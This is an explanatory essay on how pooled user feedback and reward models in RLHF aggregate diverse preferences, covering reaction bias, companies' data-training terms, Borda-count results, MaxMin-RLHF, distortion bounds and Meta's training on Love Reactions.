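Different groups of users also ask about different topics. Users with typically masculine first names are more likely to ask for technical help or for images and other media, the two topics with the lowest ratios. A pooled average therefore partly reflects who asked and what they asked about.

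### The people who react

Only about one answer in a thousand draws a reaction, so who reacts matters a great deal. Suppose that enthusiasts send 10% of all messages and react to 0.5% of the answers they get, while everyone else sends the other 90% and reacts to 0.05%. Out of a million answers, enthusiasts react to 500 of the 100,000 they receive, and everyone else reacts to 450 of the remaining 900,000. Enthusiasts therefore supply about 53% of the reactions, although they send only 10% of the messages.

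Now suppose that each reaction is a vote between a chatty style and a plain one. The chatty style wins 80% of the votes from enthusiasts and 30% of the votes from everyone else. That gives it 400 votes from enthusiasts and 135 from the rest, or 56% of the total. If every answer had produced a vote, it would have received 35%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the reactions would score the chatty style about 0.25 higher than the plain one, while a model fitted to everyone's preferences would score it about 0.6 lower.

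Collecting ten times as many reactions would only make the company more confident in the same 56%. It could instead give each reaction from an enthusiast a tenth of the weight, which brings the result back to 35%. To do this, it needs to know which group each reaction came from and how often that group reacts. It also has to assume that the people who react think like the silent members of their group, which it cannot check from reactions alone.

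### Which conversations a company may train on

Consumer terms also affect whose feedback a company can use. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal plans unless the user opts out. It does not train on Temporary Chats or, by default, on data from business accounts. But if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

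Anthropic's rules for Claude are similar. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train its models on consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it or has joined a programme such as its Trusted Testers. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team. It does not train on incognito chats. According to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Anthropic previously used chats for training only if users had turned the setting on, but the new terms allowed it unless they turned the setting off. Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Someone who turns the setting off later keeps their new and stored chats out of future training, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*,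 this doesn't affect training that has already started.

When a user sends Anthropic a rating, the company stores the whole conversation with it for up to five years and may train on it, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it makes it hard to tell from ratings whether the same people keep asking for a different kind of answer, or to correct for people who rate more often.

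Beebom reported that Google has human reviewers work on Gemini chats to train and improve the model. The article was written when opting out of training in ChatGPT's settings also turned off chat history, so it is a weak guide to Google's current terms.

When a user opts out, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore lose that person's ordinary follow-up messages as training data but can still use any conversation the person rates. In the invented example, if a third of the less active group opted out and no enthusiasts did, the enthusiasts' share of usable messages would rise from 10% to about 14%, while their share of reactions would stay at 53%. People who opt out may also use chatbots differently, for example to discuss their health or their clients' affairs. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use can't show whether they do, because its sample of messages excludes people who opted out.

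## What one reward model learns when users disagree

Weighting reactions by group corrects for some groups clicking more than others. But even if every user voted carefully, a company would still have to fit one set of scores to people who want different answers.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented company whose chatbot helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer answers that leave it out, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority have a few lines less to read, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

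In this example, the customer's income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning information that affects people's judgements but that the reward model does not receive. The term covers who the person is, which instructions an annotator received, and even a lapse of attention.

They tested the effect on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators judged half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, without labels showing whether each pair had been judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. Then they gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

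| Judgements used for training | Scored the rule-breaking answer above the safe one | Agreed with annotators on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model falls between the other two, a compromise that matches neither set of instructions. A company could fix this here by labelling each judgement with its instructions, but when the hidden context is a user's income or faith, the company usually has no label to add.

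### Scores follow the share of comparisons won

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to mixed users ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of pairwise comparisons each one wins. The reason is short. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, counting everybody's votes. Fitting adjusts the scores until the wins that the formula predicts for each answer equal the wins it received:

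$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b) \quad \text{for every answer } a.$$

The left side rises whenever $r(a)$ rises, so if two answers face the same competitors, the one with more wins must have the higher score. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that the reward model can give any answer any score, and that every pair is compared equally often. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a version in which some answers come up more often than others, so wins against the common answers count for more.

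With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, but with three the results can differ. Suppose 55 of 100 users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, while the other 45 rank them B, C, A, and everyone judges every pair. A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin. But all 100 users prefer B to C, so B wins 145 of its 200 comparisons, A wins 110 and C wins 45. The reward model scores B highest, although most users would rather have A than B. Without C in the comparisons, A would have scored highest.

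Casper and colleagues' remark that the majority wins is therefore exactly right when there are two answers, but only roughly right when there are more. The ranking also depends on which other answers the company's model writes, and Zhang and colleagues found that those tend to reflect similar preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55 users who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first with 110 comparisons won, ahead of C with 100 and B with 90. One anonymous user among millions gains nothing from misreporting, but an organised group might.

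### A small majority preference against a strong minority one

Winning comparisons is a poor guide to how much people gain from an answer. To show this with numbers, let B be the admissions answer that leaves out the Pell Grant and A the one that includes it. Following Gölz and colleagues, give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and let each user choose with some randomness:

$$P(\text{user prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(A) - u(B)]\big).$$

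Here $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost never pick the one they value less. Suppose $\beta = 5$, 80% of users are well off and prefer B by 0.15, and the other 20% are poorer and prefer A by 0.9. These gaps are invented.

A well-off user picks B with probability $\sigma(0.75) = 0.679$. A poorer user picks B with probability $\sigma(-4.5) = 0.011$. Across all users,

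$$P(B \text{ wins}) = 0.8 \times 0.679 + 0.2 \times 0.011 = 0.546.$$

The reward model therefore scores B above A by $\ln(0.546/0.454)$, or about 0.18. The average utilities point the other way:

$$\text{average advantage of } A = 0.2 \times 0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.18 - 0.12 = 0.06.$$

The ranking is wrong because votes only partly reflect how much users care. The poorer users care six times as much as the well-off ones, but their choices are only 2.7 times as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 18). Even if the poorer users preferred A by 1, the largest gap the scale allows, B would still win 54.5% of comparisons. A has the higher average utility once poorer users make up more than about 14% of the total, but it wins most comparisons only when their share passes about 27%. Between those two shares, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with lower average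 utility.

Randomness in users' choices helps a little. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that users always choose the answer they value more, in which case B would win 80% of comparisons and the score gap would be about 1.4. In the noisy version, well-off users pick A almost a third of the time, which gives some information about how weakly they prefer B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when users choose without noise, the Borda count replaces each user's utility for an answer with its percentile, the share of answers that user values less. One student's top answer may decide whether they can afford college, while another student's is only slightly clearer than the rest, but both count the same.

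However, a company might not want to give strong feelings their full weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The example also uses consistency to measure how much someone cares. A person can reliably choose one date format over another without caring much, and the formula would still assign the two formats a large difference in utility.

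Pooling is harmless under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if users' departures from the average are random, unrelated from one answer to the next, and spread in the same way for every answer. Scattered individual quirks may come close to meeting these conditions, but a group's shared strong need for one particular answer does not.

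### From a narrow win to a default

Training then acts on the scores. The objective described earlier balances the score against drift from the starting model. Write $\lambda$ for the weight on drift, since $\beta$ now describes the users. The chatbot that does best on this objective gives each answer $x$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. If $\lambda = 1$, the trained chatbot writes B 54.6% of the time, the same as its share of the vote. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the figure is 86%, and at $\lambda = 0.02$ it is more than 99.9%. As the penalty weakens, a narrow win in the votes becomes what nearly everyone gets.

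Poorer students receive B as often as anyone else. For every 100 users, replacing A with B gives 80 people 0.15 each (12 in total) and takes 0.9 from each of the other 20 (18 in total).

If users agree on most of the pairs in a company's benchmark, its reward model's overall accuracy can hide poor predictions where they disagree. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the pooled judgements of simulated users. In one test, two users ranked four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and worst but not on the order of the middle two. The pooled model predicted 94.9% of all choices correctly but only 63.3% of the disputed ones. In another test, one user chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and only pairs on which they differed were kept. The pooled model's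 accuracy there was 49.8%, which is unsurprising because any single ranking must be wrong about one of two users who disagree.

### Why the votes don't reveal the groups

Even a better algorithm could not find the two groups in the data, because very different populations can produce the same tally of single, unlabelled votes, as with the 73 votes out of 100 earlier. If everyone preferred B by 0.037, B would win the same 54.6% of comparisons, but it would also be the better answer on average.

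Having more answers to compare does not always help. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a constructed population in which a small group values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at some small amount. They set the group sizes so that every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. With $\beta = 5$ and the small amount set to 0.1, the small group needs to be about 20% of users. The special answer is then worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, but because every pair is tied, no method can identify the special answer from the votes better than by guessing. This is a worst case designed for the proof, and in real populations the win rates will usually give some evidence of which answer is worth more on average.

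Two judgements from the same person can help distinguish the special answer from the others. Suppose each user in the constructed population compares the special answer with two others, and the company knows that both votes came from one person. About 31% of users would choose the special answer both times, because the users who like it nearly always choose it. For any other answer the figure would be 25%. Many judgements of the same pair by one person would reveal more, since the rate at which she changes her mind depends on the size of the gap in her utilities. Both methods require knowing which votes came from the same person, and Anthropic removes that link from ratings to protect privacy.

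Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial substitute that needs no links. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that hidden context matters. On the Anthropic data, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated scores when the team trained on helpfulness judgements alone, 77% with harmlessness alone and 53% with the two pooled. The method therefore detected the missing instructions without having them as input. However, it assumes that a user's liking for one answer is independent of their liking for another, which is untrue of groups with consistent tastes. It also cannot distinguish divided opinion from careless voting, because both widen the range.

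### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ask how much a group loses when a company trains on one pooled reward, and they call their answer an impossibility result. They assume that users fall into groups and that group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the judgements. For a single pair of answers, the distance between two groups is the difference between their probabilities of choosing A. In the admissions example, poorer users choose A with probability 0.989 and well-off users with probability 0.321, so the distance is 0.668.

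A pooled reward model fits the average of the groups' choices, weighted by their shares. It predicts that users choose A 45.4% of the time, which is 0.535 too low for the poorer group. That error equals the distance between the groups multiplied by the share of judgements from outside that group, $0.668 \times 0.8$. Chakraborty and colleagues generalise this to several groups by replacing the distance with $\epsilon$, which measures how much further group $u$ is from some other group than any remaining group is. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. In the proof, the minority is the group furthest from the others, so in principle it could be a large group.

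An error in predicted choices implies an error in scores, and an error in scores implies a chatbot different from the one the group would have chosen. The alignment gap is the reward, judged by the group's own scores and after the drift penalty, that it would get from a chatbot trained only for it, minus what it gets from the pooled one. Chakraborty and colleagues state that

$$\text{gap}(u) \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa}{64\,\lambda^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{D^2}.$$

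The reward model in the proof scores each answer with a learned weighted sum of its numerical features. $D$ is the largest size the list of features can have, and $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is near zero when some features are almost redundant. $L$ is 1 divided by the lowest probability the chatbot assigns to any answer.

The last step of the proof should use the square of the error in scores but uses the error itself, so the argument supports $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$ instead of $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. The bound still grows as a group becomes more different or contributes fewer judgements, but the amounts change. When a group's share falls from 20% to 5%, $(1-\eta)^2$ rises from 0.64 to 0.90. Halving $\epsilon$ cuts the bound to a quarter. For a small group, the bound therefore depends much more on how unusual its preferences are than on its exact size.

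The proof also relies on the strong assumptions that the data are unlimited and that the Bradley–Terry formula exactly fits both each group's choices and the pooled choices. An average of several Bradley–Terry models generally does not follow the formula when there are three or more answers, and Gölz and colleagues base one of their own proofs on that mismatch.

A positive lower bound on the gap can still be tiny, because it shrinks in proportion to the lowest probability that the chatbot gives any answer. Any particular paragraph has a minute probability, so for a real chatbot the guaranteed gap is close to zero. The true gap may be much larger, but only experiments can show whether it is.

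Chakraborty and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, they trained the small model GPT‑2 to write film reviews, using simulated judgements of which 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the second group wanted. But the team's method, which trains for whichever group is worst off, produced reviews that were both positive and short. The experiment therefore shows that pooled training neglected the smaller group, not that one chatbot couldn't serve both.

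The second set used a larger model, Tulu 2, with GPT‑4 playing the users. One group wanted answers a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The team varied the mix of the two groups in the training data and measured how often the pooled reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of groups in training | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
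|---|---|---|
| 1:1 (equal) | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the decline in reward-model accuracy comes at 2:1, when the smaller group still supplies a third of the judgements. After chatbot training at 10:1, GPT‑4, judging for the smaller group, preferred the trained chatbot to the starting one only about 45% of the time. The same happened with two other pairs of opposed groups. Each comparison used 50 test prompts, so chance could explain a result that far below 50%, and the decline in reward-model accuracy is the stronger evidence.

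These simulated users had the same preferences whatever the prompt said. Real users often say what they need, and the theorem allows for this because it defines each group's preferences for a given prompt. If a student writes that her family cannot pay for college, well-off and poorer judges would probably both prefer the answer that mentions the grant. For that prompt, $\epsilon$ is close to zero, and so is the bound. The same applies to anything else the product adds to the input, such as a remembered fact about the user. The theorem does not cover how well a chatbot infers needs from such clues.

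The Pell Grant example has more force when the student asks only "How do I apply to college?" Even then, a chatbot could ask about her finances or add one sentence saying that low-income families should look into the grant. Well-off users would slightly prefer an answer without that sentence, but the difference might be too small for anyone to care about. This is an easy case because one answer can serve both groups, which is impossible when some users need an answer simple enough for a child and others want one that only a specialist could follow.

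### The Sign Estimator

If a company must use one ranking, it could at least try to put the answer with the highest average utility first. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study why the usual fit fails to do so. They assume that the differences between the features of paired answers follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, the pooled reward model recovers a weighted average of users' preferences, in which each user's weight is the average of

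$$P(1-P),$$

where $P$ is the chance that the user picks a given answer from a pair. This quantity is largest, at 0.25, for someone who is undecided, and it falls towards zero for someone who is certain. On the admissions pair it is 0.218 for a well-off user and 0.011 for a poorer one, a twentieth as much. The pooled fit therefore gives the least weight to the users who are surest of what they want.

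Their own example has the same structure as the admissions case. In it, 70% of users prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% dislike it by $M$ units, where $M$ has no upper limit. The option still wins at least 51% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it above the alternative however much the 30% lose.

Aouad and colleagues propose a different measure of error for fitting the reward model. The usual measure favors scores that match how often each answer wins. Their Sign Estimator instead chooses scores so that the answer the user picked has the higher score in as many votes as possible. In the earlier example with 55 and 45 users, it would rank A first, because A wins a majority against both B and C, whereas the usual fit puts B first.

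This ranks answers correctly by average utility if users are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every user who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. In each pair, the majority then prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Many economists' models of consumer choice make this symmetry assumption. The method needs no record of who voted, and a company could use it by replacing one formula in its existing training code. When utilities are linear in the features, its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

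Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on simulated users modelled on real people, without forcing their preferences to be symmetric. Its estimates differed from the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, against 12% for the usual method. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preference from 63 degrees to 41, which is still far from zero.

The correction does not help the poorer students. Well-off users are 0.21 from the average on one side and poorer users are 0.84 on the other, so the population is far from symmetric. B still wins 54.6% of the votes, and the Sign Estimator still ranks it first. For the same reason, the estimator would choose the wrong option in the 70/30 example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise the standard method. No rule for single, unlabelled votes could get every such case right, because a population that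 mildly prefers B can produce the same data.

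## How much users lose on average

Putting two answers in the wrong order harms users more when they value one answer much more than the other. Theorists have therefore tried to work out how much worse off pooled training leaves people, and two of their results are compatible although they sound like opposites. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Gölz and colleagues presented situations in which RLHF serves the average user very badly. In 2026 Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that it serves the average user decently. Nika Haghtalab of the University of California, Berkeley, worked on both papers.

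### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, a term they take from voting theory. Suppose a company trains a chatbot by some method $f$ on votes from a population $\mathcal{D}$. Then

$$\text{distortion}(f, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{\max_{\pi}\ \text{AvgUtil}(\pi)}{\text{AvgUtil}(\pi_f)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is any chatbot, described by the probability that it gives each possible answer to a prompt, and $\pi_f$ is the chatbot that the method produces from unlimited votes. AvgUtil is the population's average utility, between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 means that users get as much utility on average as the best single chatbot would give them, and 2 means that they get half as much. The method's distortion is the highest value over all possible populations. If training can move the chatbot only a certain distance from the starting model, the best chatbot in the numerator must stay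 within the same limit. The penalty on drift described earlier amounts to such a limit.

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which can't be determined from votes. In the invented admissions example, 80% of users mildly prefer B and 20% badly need A. Their votes depend only on the gap between the two answers, so they would vote the same way in both of the following cases. If each user values the less-liked answer at 0, A is worth 0.18 on average and B 0.12, so a chatbot that always writes B has a distortion of 1.5. If each user instead values the preferred answer at 0.95, with the same gaps, the averages are 0.83 and 0.77 and the distortion is 1.08.

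### The loss that no method can avoid

As the admissions example showed, votes understate strong preferences. At $\beta = 5$, if the gap in utility grows tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, the vote ends up only four times as far from an even split.

Gölz and colleagues turn this into a bound with their constructed population, in which every pair of answers is tied although the special answer, which only a small group values, is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other. With many answers, a guess will almost always miss it. As everyone else's small utility shrinks towards zero, the ratio rises to

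$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

No method that uses one vote per user can guarantee a lower distortion than this. The table gives its value for four levels of consistency. It also gives the square of that value, which is the most that a pooled reward model can lose when nothing limits drift.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Most that a pooled reward model can lose |
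|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case is worse when users always pick the better answer, because their choices don't show how much better it is. In classical voting theory, which assumes voters are this consistent, the Borda count has infinite distortion.

Without a limit on drift, training on a pooled reward model produces a chatbot that always writes the answer with the highest Borda count. Its worst-case distortion at $\beta = 5$ is somewhere above 2.53 and at most 6.42, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable loss. Direct Preference Optimization, a common shortcut that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

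Collecting several linked votes from each user could reveal the special answer, but it doesn't necessarily help. Gölz and colleagues adjust the group sizes so that the special answer narrowly loses to every other one. Users then lose as much as before under any method that never favours such an answer, and this includes most sensible voting rules.

Gölz and colleagues don't consider the unavoidable loss alarming. If a user picks her least favourite answer over her favourite 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, which they call "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". With that bound, users get at least about 43% of the average utility they could have had.

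### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Rémi Munos and colleagues, reaches this bound exactly. It uses win rates directly instead of scores, and treats training as a game between two players who each choose a mix of answers. A player's payoff is the share of comparisons their answers win minus the share they lose. The trained chatbot uses the mix that no other mix can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium.

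Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A chatbot that always wrote the same answer would lose to one of the others, so the equilibrium is to write each a third of the time. When one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is to always write that one. In the earlier example with 55 and 45 users, Nash learning therefore picks A, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. With only two answers, Nash learning picks the one the majority prefers, so it doesn't help the poorer applicants.

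The proof of its guarantee is short. Take $\beta = 5$ and a user who values one answer at $u$ and another at $v$. Drawing straight lines above and below the curve $\sigma$ shows that her chance of choosing the first answer is limited:

$$\sigma\big(5(u - v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; 1.25\,u - 0.493\,v.$$

Now let the first answer come from the trained chatbot and the second from the chatbot with the highest average utility. The second chatbot is one of the rivals that the equilibrium has to withstand, so the trained one wins at least half the comparisons between them. Averaging over users gives

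$$0 \;\le\; 1.25\,\text{AvgUtil}(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - 0.493\,\text{AvgUtil}(\pi_{\text{best}}),$$

and the best chatbot is therefore at most $1.25/0.493 = 2.53$ times as good. The trained chatbot has hedged against every rival, including the best one, without anyone needing to know which that is. A pooled reward model offers no such protection. Its top answer has done well against the typical competitor, not necessarily against the best one, so the proof has to go through the typical competitor and loses the factor twice.

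### When training limits drift

Companies limit drift, which makes the worst case for a pooled reward model much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this using an example with only three answers, X, Y and Z. Suppose that $\beta = 5$ and that 3% of users value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. The remaining 97% value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0. Averaged over all users, Z is worth 0.97, X 0.19 and Y 0.03.

Suppose also that nearly every comparison in the training data is between Z and either X or Y. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time, mostly because of the small group that loves Y, and X beats Z 3.2% of the time. The reward model therefore scores Y slightly above X. Users choosing between X and Y would pick X 71% of the time, but the data contains too few of those comparisons to change this ranking.

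Suppose the starting model writes X and Y half the time each and almost never Z, and the limit on drift is just wide enough for training to drop one of the two. Training then drops X, and users get 0.03 on average when they could have had 0.19, a distortion of about 6.5. At $\beta = 10$, a similar population with a much smaller minority gives a distortion of about 500, and the distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. If the company also pairs answers in a way that makes some pairings far more common than others, the distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning's bound still holds in all these cases, because the limit on drift also applies to the rivals.

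Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' choices between them, so the same theory applies to its rankings. It shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, the kind of uneven pairing that worries Gölz and colleagues. They do not show that the rankings are badly wrong, and they leave open whether another way of counting the votes would do better.

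### Oko and colleagues' reply

The example with X, Y and Z depends on training data that is very different from the chatbot's own writing. Z appears in nearly every comparison, but the starting model almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting model itself, and Oko and colleagues study that case.

They find that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and not from RLHF as such. Their result assumes that users follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the company clips the rewards, which means cutting off scores outside a set range. For drift penalties in what they call a representative regime, the distortion is then of order

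$$\beta B,$$

where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. If an answer is 100 times as common in the comparisons, the logarithm is 4.6. If it is 10,000 times as common, the logarithm is 9.2, so a hundredfold increase in the mismatch only doubles the loss. When there is no mismatch, the distortion is of order $\beta$, the same as the unavoidable loss up to a constant factor. The theorem doesn't fix that constant, so RLHF could still lose several times as much as Nash learning.

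The three-answer example helps show why mismatch has to be so extreme to do much harm. If the starting model writes Z once in a million answers instead of practically never, and everything else stays the same, the distortion falls from 6.5 to about 1.3, even though Z is still about a million times as common in the comparisons as in the chatbot's writing. Z scores far above X and Y, so training uses most of the permitted drift to make Z more common, and Z is also the answer that most users value. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its lay summary that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

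### Whether a deployed product meets the conditions

The side-by-side choices that ChatGPT offers its users come closest to matching the starting model. If both answers come from the model about to be trained further, the comparisons match it by construction, and companies do collect fresh judgements as the chatbot changes. But a company may also reuse votes on models it has since retired, or pay annotators to judge answers from other sources. Under Oko's result, a modest mismatch would add little to users' average loss. OpenAI has not published which comparisons it uses for each update, how strongly it penalises drift or whether it clips rewards, so outsiders can't check how well the result applies to ChatGPT.

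Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* that when the process is repeated, the chatbot writes the answers on which the company retrains the reward model, so it influences the scores it will receive later. They show that ordinary repeated RLHF doesn't account for this influence, and they call the resulting failure alignment collapse. Matching the comparisons to the chatbot's output creates this loop, so a company can't rely on the matching condition alone as a safeguard.

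Matching also has a drawback for users whose preferred answers the model rarely writes. A company that follows Zhang and colleagues and produces more varied answers to compare moves away from the matched case. A company that doesn't may get close to the best average within its limit on drift and still leave religious users with answers they dislike. A chatbot that often wrote what they wanted might lie outside that limit, in which case distortion doesn't include their loss.

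Who votes matters as much as the answers they vote on. Gölz and colleagues assume that each vote comes from a user drawn at random from the whole population. Side-by-side choices by randomly chosen users roughly meet this assumption if most of those users respond. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are far from meeting it, because enthusiasts can supply most of them. In the earlier example, a method with perfect distortion on those clicks would maximise average utility as if half of all users were enthusiasts.

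### Who bears the loss

Even a company that met every condition would know only that the average was high. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient". Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, split the total into what each person gains or loses. They consider a chatbot that repeatedly faces a choice between two answers, and measure each user's welfare against a chatbot that picks by tossing a coin:

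$$U_n = \text{average over choices of } \Big[\, d_n \times \big(p - \tfrac12\big) \Big].$$

Here $d_n$ is how much more user $n$ values the first answer than the second, and $p$ is the probability that the chatbot writes the first. They assume that each user's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length or warmth, with weights that differ from person to person. They can then summarise the chatbot's behaviour as a list of numbers, which they call its impact, that measures how far its choices lean towards each feature. A user's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that user gives the feature.

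Suppose half of the chatbot's choices are between a detailed answer and a brief one, and the other half are between a warm answer and a plain one. All users value warmth at 1. For detail, 80% of users value it at 2, while the other 20% find it a burden and value it at −3. The chatbot always writes the warm answer. The table shows what happens as it writes the detailed answer more or less often.

| Chatbot | Writes the detailed answer | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
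|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | always | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled training, users who vote without noise | 80% of the time | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Nobody worse off than with a coin toss | 67% of the time | 0.42 | 0 | 0.33 |

The first chatbot has a distortion of 1, because no single chatbot has a higher average, but it also treats the smaller group worst. The second row is based on a result from Wojtowicz and colleagues: when users vote without noise and everyone's votes count equally on every question, pooled training has the same impact on average as letting a randomly chosen user decide. The second chatbot's average is lower than the first's, but the smaller group is better off. A company that switched from the second chatbot to the first would improve its distortion but make the smaller group, which was already losing, worse off.

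Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the chatbot with the highest average among those that harm no person or group by more than a set amount. The third row shows an example in which no harm is permitted. This limit leaves the larger group considerably worse off, and the company has to judge how much loss is justified because the mathematics does not determine it. The method also requires data on what each person or group prefers, and pooled, anonymous votes do not record this.

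The best single chatbot can be a poor standard. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a simple case in which there are two answers, and half of users value only the first while half value only the second. Any chatbot that treats everyone alike gives an average utility of 0.5 and so has a distortion of 1. A chatbot that could tell the two types of user apart would give an average utility of 1. They also point out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole, not groups within it.

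In a large product, a small average loss can hide a large loss for many users. Suppose a chatbot gives 95% of its users a utility of 0.8 and the other 5% nothing, while a better one would give everyone 0.8. The distortion, which is the better chatbot's average utility divided by the actual one's, is only 1.05. Yet at ChatGPT's size, the neglected 5% would be 60 million people.

Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to real products. The bound of 2.53 comes from a population built so that every pair of answers ties, and the exponential loss comes from one in which the data and the chatbot barely overlap. Neither measures what ChatGPT's users lose. A method with a better worst case may also do no better for a company's actual users. In the admissions example, Nash learning and a pooled reward model both put B first, so without a limit on drift they do equally badly.

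Measuring the actual loss requires people to say how much they value each answer, but companies mostly collect choices. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees instead. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on the comparisons, and used held-back ratings to estimate how much people would have enjoyed the result. Under Nash learning, the distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so that group got a little under four fifths of the enjoyment that its best single mix of coffees would have given. A method that took people's groups into account reduced the distortion to 1.08. These figures don't transfer to ChatGPT, because chatbot answers vary in far more ways than four coffees and the comparisons were simulated.

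## What happens when a model is trained on a user reaction

Meta has tried training its chatbot to earn more Love Reactions, the hearts that a few users attach to a few answers. These hearts are far from the random sample of votes that the theory of distortion assumes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the chatbot on this signal and tested them on real users. They wanted to rely less on hired annotators, whose priorities may differ from those of the people using the product.

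### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was common enough to collect in bulk, easy to read as praise or complaint, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. They then estimated how the odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving) varied with the reactions a person left on the first day, controlling for other factors such as how many prompts the person had sent.

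| First-day reaction | Change in the odds of staying when its rate rises by 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Love Reaction | multiplied by 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | multiplied by 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | multiplied by 0.93 |

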